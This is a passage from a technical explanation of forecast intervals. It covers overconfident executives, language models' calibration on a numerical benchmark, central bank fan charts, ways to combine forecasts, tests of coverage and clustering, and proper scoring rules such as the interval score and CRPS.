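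Weak arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. One survey asked how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it every year. Just over half of respondents came within a year of the right answer, 20. Those with larger errors did not give significantly narrower ranges.

Experience helped only a little. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the data to 2017 and found coverage of 24.0% from the third quarter of 2011 onwards. After a miss, an executive's next range was about 2 points wider on average, when the starting width was 12.3 points and the historical width about 41. The first miss led to an increase of 3 points, and by the ninth there was no increase. Boutros and colleagues suggest that the executives updated their beliefs sensibly but started out much too sure that the market varies little. Showing executives the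 spread of past returns before they answer would probably work better than waiting for them to learn from misses.

### Asking a language model

Language models can answer the same kind of question. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 of them for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, each model could search an archive of about 320,000 news articles any number of times before giving a lower limit, a median and an upper limit.

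No model reached 90%. The best was Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. The lowest were GLM-4.7 with 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the shortfalls are real but the order of the second and third models is uncertain. Under the same normal assumption as before, the best model's intervals were about 76% as wide as they should have been, and the worst model's were about 53% as wide. The finance chiefs did worse by this measure, but on a different and possibly harder task.

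Coverage fell as the quantities grew. Most models covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, where several covered less than half. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that models have trouble judging scale. Some of the drop may come from grouping questions by their actual answers, because an answer far larger than expected is more likely both to land in the top group and to fall outside the interval.

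More reasoning usually helped. In a test that gave models background information but no search tool, coverage of the 90% intervals changed with the reasoning effort as follows:

| Model | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | not available | 65.0% |

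Searching mainly helped the weaker models. Coverage for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 was slightly lower with the search tool (74.6% and 68.0%) than at any effort level in the table. Across all models, coverage was about 86% when the model stopped after one round of searching and 65% when it stopped after five, most likely because models searched longer on harder questions. A user could treat a long search as a reason to widen the interval.

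The prompt should always state a coverage level. Without one, coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 73.6% to 67.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, the models widened their intervals as the level rose, but not by enough, and the shortfall was largest at 95%. They asked for both limits in a single answer, so it is still unknown whether asking for each limit separately would help models as it helps people.

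These results don't carry over directly to monthly sales. Many of the questions are about single events, such as the number of confirmed deaths in an air crash, with no past values from which to measure a spread. A model that receives 60 months of sales has a much better basis for its limits. The tested models are also no longer the newest. Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, later models generally had better coverage than earlier ones, so current models may come closer to 90%.

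### Central bank fan charts

Central banks have published judgemental distributions for decades. The Bank of England began issuing fan charts for its main economic forecasts in the 1990s. A fan chart shows a set of nested intervals that widen with the horizon, shaded darkest in the middle. By the early 2020s, the Bank expected 30% of outcomes to fall in the darkest band, another 30% in the next pair of bands and 30% in the outermost pair, so the whole fan was a 90% interval. The central line was the most likely value, not the median, so when the fan was skewed upwards, more than half the probability lay above the line.

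*Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) describes how the Bank built the fans. Staff started from the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to those from 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, then widened or narrowed the fan depending on how uncertain it thought the outlook was, and tilted it towards the side where it saw more risk. This combines the past-errors method of the earlier section with judgement.

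The fan charts started from past errors, which may explain why they did better than the finance chiefs. Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, found that the fan charts for inflation were relatively well calibrated and those for economic growth less so. Quantile regressions beat the fan charts in some respects, especially in the tails.

Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, nevertheless advised the Bank to drop its fan charts. He found that the committee's adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data and gave a false sense of precision. The committee also adjusted each fan separately, although a greater risk of high inflation should change the outlook for growth and unemployment too. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in them. He recommended publishing the record of past errors,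 a discussion of risks, and alternative scenarios.

Good calibration for inflation doesn't fully answer this criticism, because it could have come from the past errors used to build the fans, with the committee's adjustments adding nothing. Comparing the published fans with versions built from past errors alone would show whether the adjustments helped. If they didn't, the Bank could have dropped them and kept publishing charts that outsiders can check.

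The Bank of England said it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. In April 2026, with war in Iran making energy prices hard to predict, the Bank published three scenarios instead of a single forecast, as Reuters (2026) reported. Its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) has a central projection, in which inflation rises to around 5% by mid-2027, and two scenarios, one assuming another sharp rise in energy prices and the other assuming weaker demand. The central projection, once the committee's best collective judgement, is now a baseline that a majority of the committee considers reasonable, according to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

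*BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* reports that former committee members told Central Banking that scenarios suit such uncertain times. Scenarios show what would cause high or low inflation, which a fan chart does not. But the overview of the November report attaches no probabilities to them, so a firm that needs the 90th percentile of inflation has to supply its own probabilities. Nobody can count how often outcomes fell inside a scenario, either.

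### Averaging quantiles or averaging probabilities

A firm may have several forecasts for the same month, from different managers, models or both. Suppose one forecaster expects 480 units and another 520, and both give normal distributions with a standard deviation of 20. The firm can combine them in two simple ways.

The firm can average the quantiles at each level:

$$\bar Q(\tau) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[Q_1(\tau) + Q_2(\tau)\right].$$

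The two 90th percentiles are about 506 and 546, which average to 526. The 10th percentiles average to 474, so the 80% interval is 474 to 526. It has the same width as each original interval and lies midway between them.

Alternatively, the firm can average the probabilities at each sales figure:

$$\bar F(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[F_1(y) + F_2(y)\right].$$

The first forecaster gives a 99.8% probability that sales will be at or below 537, and the second gives 80.2%. The average is 90%, so 537 is the combined 90th percentile. The 80% interval is 463 to 537, which is 74 units wide instead of 51. The combined variance is 800, the average of the two variances (400) plus the variance of the two centres (also 400), so the standard deviation is 28.3. Unlike averaging quantiles, averaging probabilities therefore adds the forecasters' disagreement to the uncertainty.

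Which interval is better depends mostly on whether the forecasters' own ranges are wide enough. Assume that their errors are normal, unbiased and equally large, with a correlation of 0.5. The error of the average forecast then has a standard deviation of √0.75, or 87%, of each forecaster's own. The table compares the coverage of the two 80% intervals when the forecasters are right about their errors and when the errors are really twice as large:

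| Combined interval | True standard deviation 20 | True standard deviation 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged quantiles, 474 to 526 | 86% | 54% |
| Averaged probabilities, 463 to 537 | 97% | 71% |

If the forecasters are well calibrated, averaging their quantiles gives ranges that are slightly too wide, because some of their errors cancel, and averaging their probabilities gives ranges that are far too wide. If they are as overconfident as most people are, averaging probabilities restores some of the missing width. The gap between two forecasts can help show whether the forecasters are overconfident. If each forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the difference between the forecasts also has a standard deviation of 20, so a gap of 40 should be rare. If such gaps occur often, the stated ranges are probably too narrow.

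The best way to combine forecasts also depends on why they disagree. In the earlier example, a contract would bring sales of 800 if signed and 200 if not. Suppose one forecaster expects a signature and the other a refusal. Averaging their quantiles gives a narrow range around 500, which both consider almost impossible, while averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities. Averaging quantiles is the better choice when two analysts use the same data and differ only because of estimation errors in their models, since a forecast between the two is then sensible.

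Both averages are sensitive to a mistake by one forecaster. Suppose four forecasters expect 500 units and a fifth enters 800 through a typing error, all with a standard deviation of 20. Averaging quantiles gives an 80% interval of 534 to 586, which contains none of the forecasts' centres. Averaging probabilities gives 477 to 800. Taking the median of the five quantiles at each level gives 474 to 526, the same interval as each of the four correctly entered forecasts.

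Quantiles are also easier to combine than probabilities when forecasters submit only a few levels, as they did for the COVID-19 forecast ensemble discussed later. Averaging probabilities requires each forecaster's whole distribution, so the firm would have to interpolate between the submitted quantiles and guess the tails.

### Quantile regression averaging

Both averages take the forecasters' stated widths as given. Quantile regression averaging, which Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron introduced in 2014 for electricity prices, ignores them. It uses only the point forecasts, and learns from past outcomes how far the quantiles should lie from them. For two forecasters with point forecasts $m_1$ and $m_2$, it fits

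$$\hat Q_\tau(Y) = a_\tau + b_\tau m_1 + c_\tau m_2,$$

which is the quantile regression described earlier, with other people's forecasts as the inputs in place of last month's sales.

Suppose the fitted 0.9 quantile is 43 + 0.3m₁ + 0.7m₂ and the fitted 0.1 quantile is −43 + 0.7m₁ + 0.3m₂. Forecasts of m₁ = 480 and m₂ = 520 then give an 80% interval of 449 to 551. The formulas don't use the forecasters' claimed standard deviation of 20, so the interval can be twice as wide as theirs if past errors were that large. If both forecasts are 500, the interval narrows to 457 to 543. Swapping the original forecasts, so that m₁ = 520 and m₂ = 480, narrows it further to 465 to 535, although the forecasters disagree as much as before. Adding the absolute difference between the forecasts as another input lets the width depend on the size of the disagreement, whichever forecast is higher.

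The method did well in the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014, where the top two teams in the electricity price contest used versions of it. It suits organisations that have collected point forecasts for years without recording any ranges. However, it needs a long record from the same forecasters. Sixty months of data contain too few outcomes beyond each end of an 80% interval to estimate three coefficients reliably. The coefficients also become unstable when the forecasts are nearly identical or numerous. With a large panel, analysts often replace the individual forecasts with a few principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted combinations of them.

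## Checking coverage against outcomes

Quantiles from a formula, a neural network or a sales manager can all be checked by comparing many past intervals with what happened. Counting the misses is easy, but collecting intervals that the forecaster could have issued at the time takes more care.

### Building the record

Few firms keep an archive of old intervals, so forecasters usually recreate one with a rolling-origin evaluation. It moves through the past data in the same way as the earlier method of measuring forecast errors, but records intervals:

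1. At each past origin, hide everything that became known later, fit the model to the rest and write down the interval for each horizon.
2. Mark each interval as a hit if it contained the outcome, and otherwise as a miss below or a miss above.
3. For each horizon, divide the number of hits by the number of intervals to get the empirical coverage, and count the misses on each side.

In step 1, the forecaster must leave out future sales, later revisions to past figures, the actual values of inputs that were still unknown at the forecast date, and any settings chosen by looking at the whole series. With a pre-trained model, it may be impossible to tell whether the training data included the test months.

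For intervals built from past errors, as for fitted quantile lines, good coverage on the data used to set the limits is no evidence that the limits are right. The limits at each origin may use only the errors known by then, and the error of an h-month-ahead forecast is known only h months later. The software described in *conformalForecast* (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026) enforces this delay at every horizon.

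The delay leaves a firm with 60 months of sales few or no intervals to check. Rough 80% limits need at least nine errors. With a 36-month fitting window, the ninth one-month error becomes known in month 45, so the firm can check only the 15 intervals for months 46 to 60. The ninth twelve-month error becomes known in month 56, and the next twelve-month forecast is for month 68, after the data end, so the firm can't check any intervals at that horizon.

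### Counting each side separately

Suppose a forecaster issues 100 intervals at the 80% level, and sales fall below two of them and above 18. Coverage is exactly 80%, but both limits are too low. The lower limit is really the 0.02 quantile, and the upper limit is the 0.82 quantile.

If sales follow the normal distribution of the running example, limits with these miss rates are 418 and 537 units, whereas the correct limits are 449 and 551. The centre of the interval is 23 units too low, which alone would reduce coverage to 73%, but the interval is also 16% too wide, which brings coverage back to 80%. A firm that stocks up to the upper limit will run out in 18% of months, rather than the 10% it expected.

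### How much coverage varies by chance

Correct intervals rarely contain exactly the stated share of outcomes. If each of n intervals independently has an 80% chance of a hit, the standard error of the coverage is √(0.8 × 0.2/n). The last column below extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 80%:

| Intervals checked | Standard error (points) | Unremarkable coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10.3 | 60% to 100% |
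| 60 | 5.2 | 70% to 90% |
| 100 | 4.0 | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | 2.0 | 76% to 84% |
| 1,600 | 1.0 | 78% to 82% |

The earlier record of 45 hits in 60 months, or 75%, is about one standard error below the nominal 80%, so it is no evidence of a fault. Monthly records are too short to detect small differences in coverage, because reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 1,600 months, or 133 years. For 95% intervals, the forecaster expects three misses in 60 months, and anything from one to six is unremarkable.

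Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, gave bank supervisors a formal test. Banks forecast a quantile called value at risk, a loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability, and supervisors need to know whether actual losses exceed it too often. The test compares the probability of the record under the stated coverage p with its probability under the observed coverage p̂. For x hits in n intervals, the statistic is

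$$LR = 2\left[x\ln\frac{\hat p}{p} + (n-x)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p}\right].$$

With 71 hits in 100 and a stated level of 80%, this gives

$$2\left[71\ln\frac{0.71}{0.80} + 29\ln\frac{0.29}{0.20}\right] = 2\,(-8.474 + 10.775) = 4.60.$$

The record is about ten times as probable if the true coverage is 71% as if it is 80%. When the intervals are correct, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects 80% coverage. With 72 hits, the statistic would have been 3.67, and the test would not have rejected it.

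The test can show that intervals are wrong, but passing it is weak evidence that they are right. If true coverage is 70%, the test on 100 monthly intervals detects the fault only 62% of the time. At 75%, it does so only 21% of the time.

The test can also be applied to each tail separately. In the record with two misses below and 18 above, the statistic for overall coverage is zero. When each side is tested against its expected 10%, the statistic is 10.3 for the misses below and 5.9 for the misses above, so both limits fail. A limit would have passed with 5 to 16 misses.

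All of this assumes that the intervals hit or miss independently, which is false for overlapping forecasts. The twelve-month forecasts made in January and February share eleven of their twelve monthly shocks, so they tend to hit or miss together. Wang and Girolimetto describe h-step forecast errors as roughly a moving average of order h − 1, so errors are correlated when their forecast origins are fewer than h periods apart.

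If sales follow a random walk with normal shocks, 100 consecutive twelve-month intervals carry about as much information on coverage as 17 independent ones. The standard error is nearly 10 points, so coverage of 65% would not be surprising even if the forecasts were correct, and Kupiec's threshold would reject far too many correct forecasts. Keeping only every twelfth forecast removes the overlap but leaves eight or nine intervals. Overlap loses much less information at two months, where 100 intervals carry about as much as 75 independent ones.

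### Misses that come in clusters

A firm may be able to absorb one month of unsold stock but not three in a row. Counting hits doesn't show whether the misses were consecutive. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, criticised testing overall coverage while assuming that errors always have the same variance. When a series alternates between calm and volatile periods, the misses from constant-width intervals cluster in the volatile periods.

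His test for clustering checks whether a miss is more likely after a miss than after a hit. Take a record of 25 months, with H for a hit and M for a miss:

HHHHHH MMM HHHHHHHHH MM HHHHH

There are 20 hits, so coverage is exactly 80%. The 24 pairs of neighbouring months are distributed as follows:

| This month | Next month a hit | Next month a miss | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 17 | 2 | 11% |
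| Miss | 2 | 3 | 60% |

The test compares a model with separate miss rates after a hit and after a miss, here 2/19 and 3/5, to a model with a single rate of 5/24. The record's log probability is −9.76 with two rates and −12.28 with one. The test statistic is twice the difference, 5.05, which exceeds the threshold of 3.84. If the same five misses had come at regular five-month intervals, the statistic would have been 2.7.

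Christoffersen also combined the coverage and clustering tests into one. The combined statistic for this record is 5.06, below the threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the record passes. The coverage part adds almost nothing to the statistic here, but including it raises the threshold. A forecaster who mainly worries about clustering should therefore look at the clustering test separately.

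These thresholds are only approximate in a record this short. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2003), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, recommend simulating many records of independent misses and counting how often the test statistic is at least as large as the real one. They also criticise the clustering test for checking only the previous period. Their alternative uses the gaps between misses. If 80% intervals are correct, the average gap is five months, and the chance that a gap ends next month doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. Clustering produces too many short gaps and too many long ones. In the record above, the gaps are 1, 1, 10 and 1. In realistic simulations, the gap test detected faulty forecasts more often than the earlier tests.

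Berkowitz and O'Brien examined the value-at-risk forecasts of six large US banks and found fewer misses than expected, so a simple count would have been reassuring. But the misses were large and appeared to come close together, at several banks around the same time.

Clustered misses indicate a fault only when the forecasts don't overlap. Correct twelve-month intervals issued every month also miss in runs, because overlapping forecasts share shocks. To avoid overlap, the forecaster can test one-month intervals or every twelfth twelve-month interval.

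Misses can also be seasonal. Intervals that fail every December may pass the clustering test because the misses are a year apart. Engle and Manganelli (1999) proposed a more general test in *CAViaR*. It subtracts the expected miss rate from the record of misses and regresses the remainder on anything known at the forecast origin, such as earlier misses, the forecast itself or the calendar year. If the quantiles are correct, nothing known in advance should help predict the remainder. A firm could add an indicator for December to the regression. Even five Decembers can be informative, because correct 80% intervals would contain the outcome in at most one of the five only 0.7% of the time. That figure assumes the firm suspected December beforehand. If it had searched all twelve months for the worst one, the chance of finding a record that bad in at least one month would be about 8%, even with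 correct intervals.

### Checking all quantiles at once

An 80% interval tests two quantiles of the predictive distribution. The probability integral transform, or PIT, tests all of them. It is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome at or below the actual one. If sales are 540 units in the running example, the PIT is 0.84. When the forecast distribution is continuous and correct, the PIT is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, because

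$$P\big(F(Y)\le u\big) = P\big(Y \le Q(u)\big) = u.$$

The forecaster computes the PIT for each past forecast and draws a histogram with, say, ten bars. Each bar should hold about a tenth of the outcomes. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, show what common faults look like using 100,000 simulated outcomes. Converted to the sales example, where the true mean is 500 and the true standard deviation is 40, three of their faulty forecasts give these shares:

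| Forecast | Lowest tenth | Middle fifth | Highest tenth | Shape | Coverage at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat | 80% |
| Standard deviation 30 | 17% | 15% | 17% | U | 66% |
| Standard deviation 80 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump | 99% |
| Mean 520 | 22% | 18% | 4% | Slope | 75% |

The shape helps diagnose why coverage is too low. The forecast with a standard deviation of 30 and the forecast with a mean of 520 both have this problem, but the first needs wider intervals and the second needs a lower centre.

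If a model outputs only deciles, counting the outcomes between neighbouring deciles gives the same ten bars. If outcomes are whole numbers, the PIT would pile up at a few values, so Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen describe a randomised version that spreads them out. For example, if the forecast gives a spare part an 85% chance of no sales and none are sold, the forecaster draws the PIT at random between 0 and 0.85.

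With 100 forecasts, a bar containing 5 to 16 outcomes is no cause for concern. About a third of histograms of correct forecasts will have at least one bar outside that range, so the overall shape is more informative than any single bar.

A forecaster can also produce a flat histogram without using the available information. Suppose sales follow the earlier autoregression, with φ = 0.7 and a mean of 500, and a forecaster ignores last month's figure and issues the long-run 80% interval, 428 to 572, every month. The histogram is flat and coverage is 80%, but after a month with 580 sales, the interval has only a 65% chance of containing the next figure. Christoffersen's test would eventually detect the problem, because the interval misses 47% of the time after a miss but only 13% of the time after a hit.

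None of these checks tests whether the forecasts capture the correlation between months. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated ten-step paths with the correct distribution at every step but the wrong correlation between steps. Histograms for single steps could not reveal the error, but histograms of each actual path's rank among the simulated paths did. A firm that needs a range for annual sales should check the range for the total as well as the monthly ranges.

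### Faults hidden by averages

Plotting coverage over a moving window, such as the latest 100 forecasts, can reveal good and bad periods that average out to the right coverage. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) plots this for 95% intervals for the stock price of American Express. A method called KT covered 92% of outcomes overall, but its 100-day coverage fell below 75% in parts of 2009 and 2015, and it once missed 15 days in a row. The paper's own method had almost the same overall coverage, 93%, and never missed more than four days in a row.

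Each window contains few forecasts, so its coverage is noisy. For correct 80% intervals, coverage in a 24-month window can easily be anywhere from 64% to 96%. Neighbouring windows share 23 of their 24 months, so one bad spell lowers the plotted coverage for two years. The lowest point of a long plot will also look bad by chance, because it is the lowest of many.

Averaging over horizons causes a similar problem. If 80% intervals cover 90% of outcomes one month ahead and 70% two months ahead, pooling the two horizons gives exactly 80%. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* separates three measures of error to bring out such faults. Let $\hat q_{h,k}$ be the forecast quantile at level $\tau_k$ and horizon h, and let $p_{h,k}$ be the share of outcomes at or below it. With H horizons and K levels, the measures are:

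- The pooled error averages over horizons first and then takes the distance from the stated level:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left|\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h} p_{h,k}-\tau_k\right|$$

- The horizon-wise error takes the distance at each horizon and then averages:

$$\frac{1}{HK}\sum_{h,k}\left|p_{h,k}-\tau_k\right|$$

- The quantile-conditioned error also separates forecasts by the value they predicted:

$$\frac{1}{HK}\sum_{h,k}\mathbb{E}\left|P\big(Y_h\le \hat q_{h,k}\mid \hat q_{h,k}\big)-\tau_k\right|$$

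The third measure detects a model whose 0.9 quantile is too high whenever it predicts high sales and too low whenever it predicts low sales. Suppose each horizon has equally many high and low predictions for the 0.9 quantile, with these shares of outcomes at or below them:

| Horizon | Low predictions | High predictions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 91% | 99% | 95% |
| Two months | 75% | 95% | 85% |

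The pooled share is 90%, so the pooled error is zero. The horizon-wise error is 5 points. The quantile-conditioned error is 5 points at one month (the average of 1 and 9) and 10 points at two months (the average of 15 and 5). Its average is therefore 7.5 points and its worst value is 10 points.

The paper proves that the measures always come in this order: pooled ≤ horizon-wise ≤ quantile-conditioned ≤ quantile-conditioned at the worst horizon. The proof uses the fact that the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. Each finer split removes one way for errors of opposite sign to cancel.

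A large gap between the first two measures means that reliability depends on the horizon, and a large gap between the second and third means that it depends on the predicted value. But the estimated gaps are positive even for perfect forecasts, because random errors cancel in pooling too. With 100 correct and independent forecasts at each of 12 horizons, chance alone gives a horizon-wise error of about 2.4 percentage points for the 0.9 quantile and a pooled error of about 0.7. The paper therefore tests each gap for significance.

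The third measure is the hardest to estimate because few forecasts predict exactly the same value. The paper fits a curve of coverage against the predicted value and requires that the curve never fall. This constraint works for models whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low, but it can entirely miss the opposite fault, where high forecasts are too low and low forecasts are too high.

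### Perfect coverage from useless intervals

Someone who knows nothing about sales can achieve 80% coverage by issuing an infinite interval four times out of five and an empty one the fifth time. Liu and colleagues include such a "trivial predictor" among their baselines. Its coverage equals the target at the end of every cycle, whatever the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes a version with finite limits, which gives the widest possible interval for the first 80% of periods and an interval of zero width for the rest. Its coverage over T periods is within 1/T of the target as long as no outcome falls exactly on the point forecast, whereas the coverage of correct intervals usually misses the target by more than that through chance.

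Christoffersen's test detects the five-month cycle because the misses are too regular. Over 100 months the statistic is 9.7. A forecaster can evade the test by choosing the empty intervals at random. Engle and Manganelli give the equivalent for a single quantile, a forecast that is either a huge positive number or a huge negative one, drawn at random with the right probabilities. The miss rate is correct and the misses are independent, but anyone who sees the forecast knows almost for certain whether it will miss, so their test includes the forecast itself among the predictors. The quantile-conditioned error also detects the problem. For a 0.9 quantile it is 18 points, while the pooled and horizon-wise errors are zero.

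A milder version can arise without any intention to cheat. Some methods widen the interval after a miss and narrow it after a hit, which keeps the running coverage close to the target. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, point out that correct intervals don't stay that close. Over 10,000 periods at the 80% level, their number of misses has a standard deviation of 40. Gui and colleagues prove that, when the data are independent draws from one distribution, a method can keep the gap between running and stated coverage after T periods within a constant multiple of 1/√T without making its period-by-period errors grow faster than they otherwise would. If the permitted gap shrinks faster than that, the method must repeatedly issue intervals that are too wide or too narrow for the period. A method whose running coverage stays very close to 80% over a long record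 may therefore give worse intervals month by month than one whose coverage varies more.

Two honest forecasters can pass every check and still differ in usefulness. In the earlier example, uncertainty about a competitor's discount raised the standard deviation of the sales error from 40 to 50 units. Suppose one forecaster learns the discount in advance and another doesn't, and the discounts are normally distributed and independent from month to month. The first forecaster's 80% intervals are 103 units wide and the second's are 128. Both have 80% coverage, balanced tails, independent misses and a flat histogram, so ranking them requires a score that penalizes width as well as misses.

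## Scoring width and misses together

The interval score, mentioned earlier, is an interval's width plus a penalty for misses, so lower is better. For a central interval from l to u with nominal level 1−α, and an outcome y, it is

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

Each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score at the 80% level, where α is 0.2, and 40 at the 95% level, where α is 0.05. Many forecasters call this measure the Winkler score, after Robert Winkler, who used it in 1972. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) called it the interval score and traced the idea to Winkler and to a 1968 paper by Dunsmore. Their report became a journal article in 2007.

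Suppose next month's sales are 580 units. With limits rounded to whole units, the running example gives these scores:

| Interval | Width | Miss | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 449 to 551 | 102 | 29 | 29 × 10 = 290 | 392 |
| 95%, 422 to 578 | 156 | 2 | 2 × 40 = 80 | 236 |

Both intervals come from the same distribution, so the lower score doesn't make the 95% interval a better forecast. The two scores use different penalties, so they aren't comparable. For a correct normal forecast, the average score is 4σφ(z)/α, where φ is the standard normal density and z the multiplier. That is 102 for 50% intervals, 140 for 80% and 187 for 95%. If a contest let forecasters choose their own level, anyone could get a better score by choosing a lower level.

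The interval score is also 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses of the two end quantiles. If the outcome is inside the interval, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to α/2 times the width. If the outcome is above u, the sum is α/2 times the width plus y − u. Multiplying by 2/α gives the width in the first case and the width plus the penalty in the second. For the 80% interval and sales of 580, the losses are 0.1 × 131 = 13.1 and 0.9 × 29 = 26.1, and ten times their sum is 392. For the 95% interval, the losses are 3.95 and 1.95, and forty times their sum is 236.

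The scaling of the quantile score can differ between software packages. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025) describes an R package whose quantile score is twice the pinball loss, so there the sum is divided by α instead.

### Why honest intervals score best

A score is proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. The interval score is proper because its expected value is lowest at the α/2 and 1−α/2 quantiles. The earlier calculation showed this for the 80% level, where the penalty is 10 per unit.

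A forecaster who believes the running example's normal distribution expects a score of 140 from reporting its 80% interval. The expected score rises to 165 if the forecaster reports 470 to 530 to look confident, and to 164 if the forecaster reports 422 to 578 to be safe.

One can construct other proper scores for central intervals by applying an increasing function to the limits and the outcome before measuring distances. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that, apart from versions that give the same rankings, the interval score is the only one that both treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when the limits and the outcome shift by the same amount.

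Simpler mixtures of width and coverage can reward strange forecasts. Suppose a firm takes the width of each interval and subtracts 228 units for a hit. With a standard deviation of 40, this works well, because the best interval is the central 80% one. But the best interval changes as the forecaster becomes less certain:

| Standard deviation | Best interval under this rule | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
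| 40 | 449 to 551 | 80% |
| 80 | 460 to 540 | 39% |
| 91 or more | 500 only | 0% |

When the uncertainty doubles, the best interval gets narrower, because each extra unit of width now adds less to the chance of a hit. In *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (Casella, Hwang and Robert, 1993), the same kind of rule leads to paradoxical intervals for the mean of a normal population. Gneiting and Raftery describe the result as an interval that shrinks to the sample mean when uncertainty is highest, yet scores better than the standard interval under the rule.

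Gneiting and Raftery also show that comparing average width among intervals with correct coverage can mislead. They simulated a series whose volatility depends on its latest value, and issued 100,000 one-step 95% intervals of three kinds:

| Interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
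| Narrowest on average with 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

The third kind reduces width by collapsing to a single value when the series is most volatile. A user who looked only at coverage and width would choose it, but its interval score is worse than that of the true quantiles because its misses are large.

Improper scores have also misled people working with real forecasts. One such score for weather ensembles is the probability the forecast gave to values within one unit of the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery tested it on 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, where the forecasts' typical error was about 1.5 times the ensemble's spread. The score was best when they multiplied the spread by 0.02, which leaves almost no uncertainty in the forecasts. Four proper scores were best with multipliers between 1.6 and 2.4.

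### Several intervals and whole distributions

Forecasters often issue several intervals from one distribution. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the score used for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States. Teams submitted a median m and 11 central intervals, from 10% to 98%. The weighted interval score combines the median's absolute error with the K interval scores:

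$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The weight α/2 cancels the 2/α in each interval score, so the weighted interval score equals twice the average pinball loss over all the submitted quantiles. For sales of 580, with a median of 500 and the 80% and 95% intervals, the terms in brackets are 40, 39.2 and 5.9. Their sum, 85.1, divided by 2.5 gives a score of 34.

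The score also splits into parts for width, misses above and misses below, which help explain why one forecaster did better than another. For instance, the 80% score of 392 is made up of 102 from width and 290 from forecasting too low.

Including every quantile level gives the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler in 1976. It has two equivalent forms:

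$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau\big(y,Q(\tau)\big)\,d\tau=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx.$$

The second form measures the distance between the forecast's cumulative function and a step from 0 to 1 at the outcome. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is its absolute error, so it can compare point forecasts with distributions. When sales are 580, the point forecast of 500 scores 80 and the normal distribution scores 58. When sales are 500, the point forecast scores 0 and the distribution scores 9. If the distribution is correct, its average score is 22.6 and the point forecast's is 31.9.

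Scores based on different sets of quantiles are not comparable, even though all of them are in units of sales:

| Quantiles scored | Score if sales are 580 | Average if the forecast is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Median only | 80 | 31.9 |
| Median and ends of the 80% and 95% intervals | 34 | 13.9 |
| Nine deciles | 64 | 24.7 |
| The Forecast Hub's 23 quantiles | 51 | 20.1 |
| Whole distribution (CRPS) | 58 | 22.6 |

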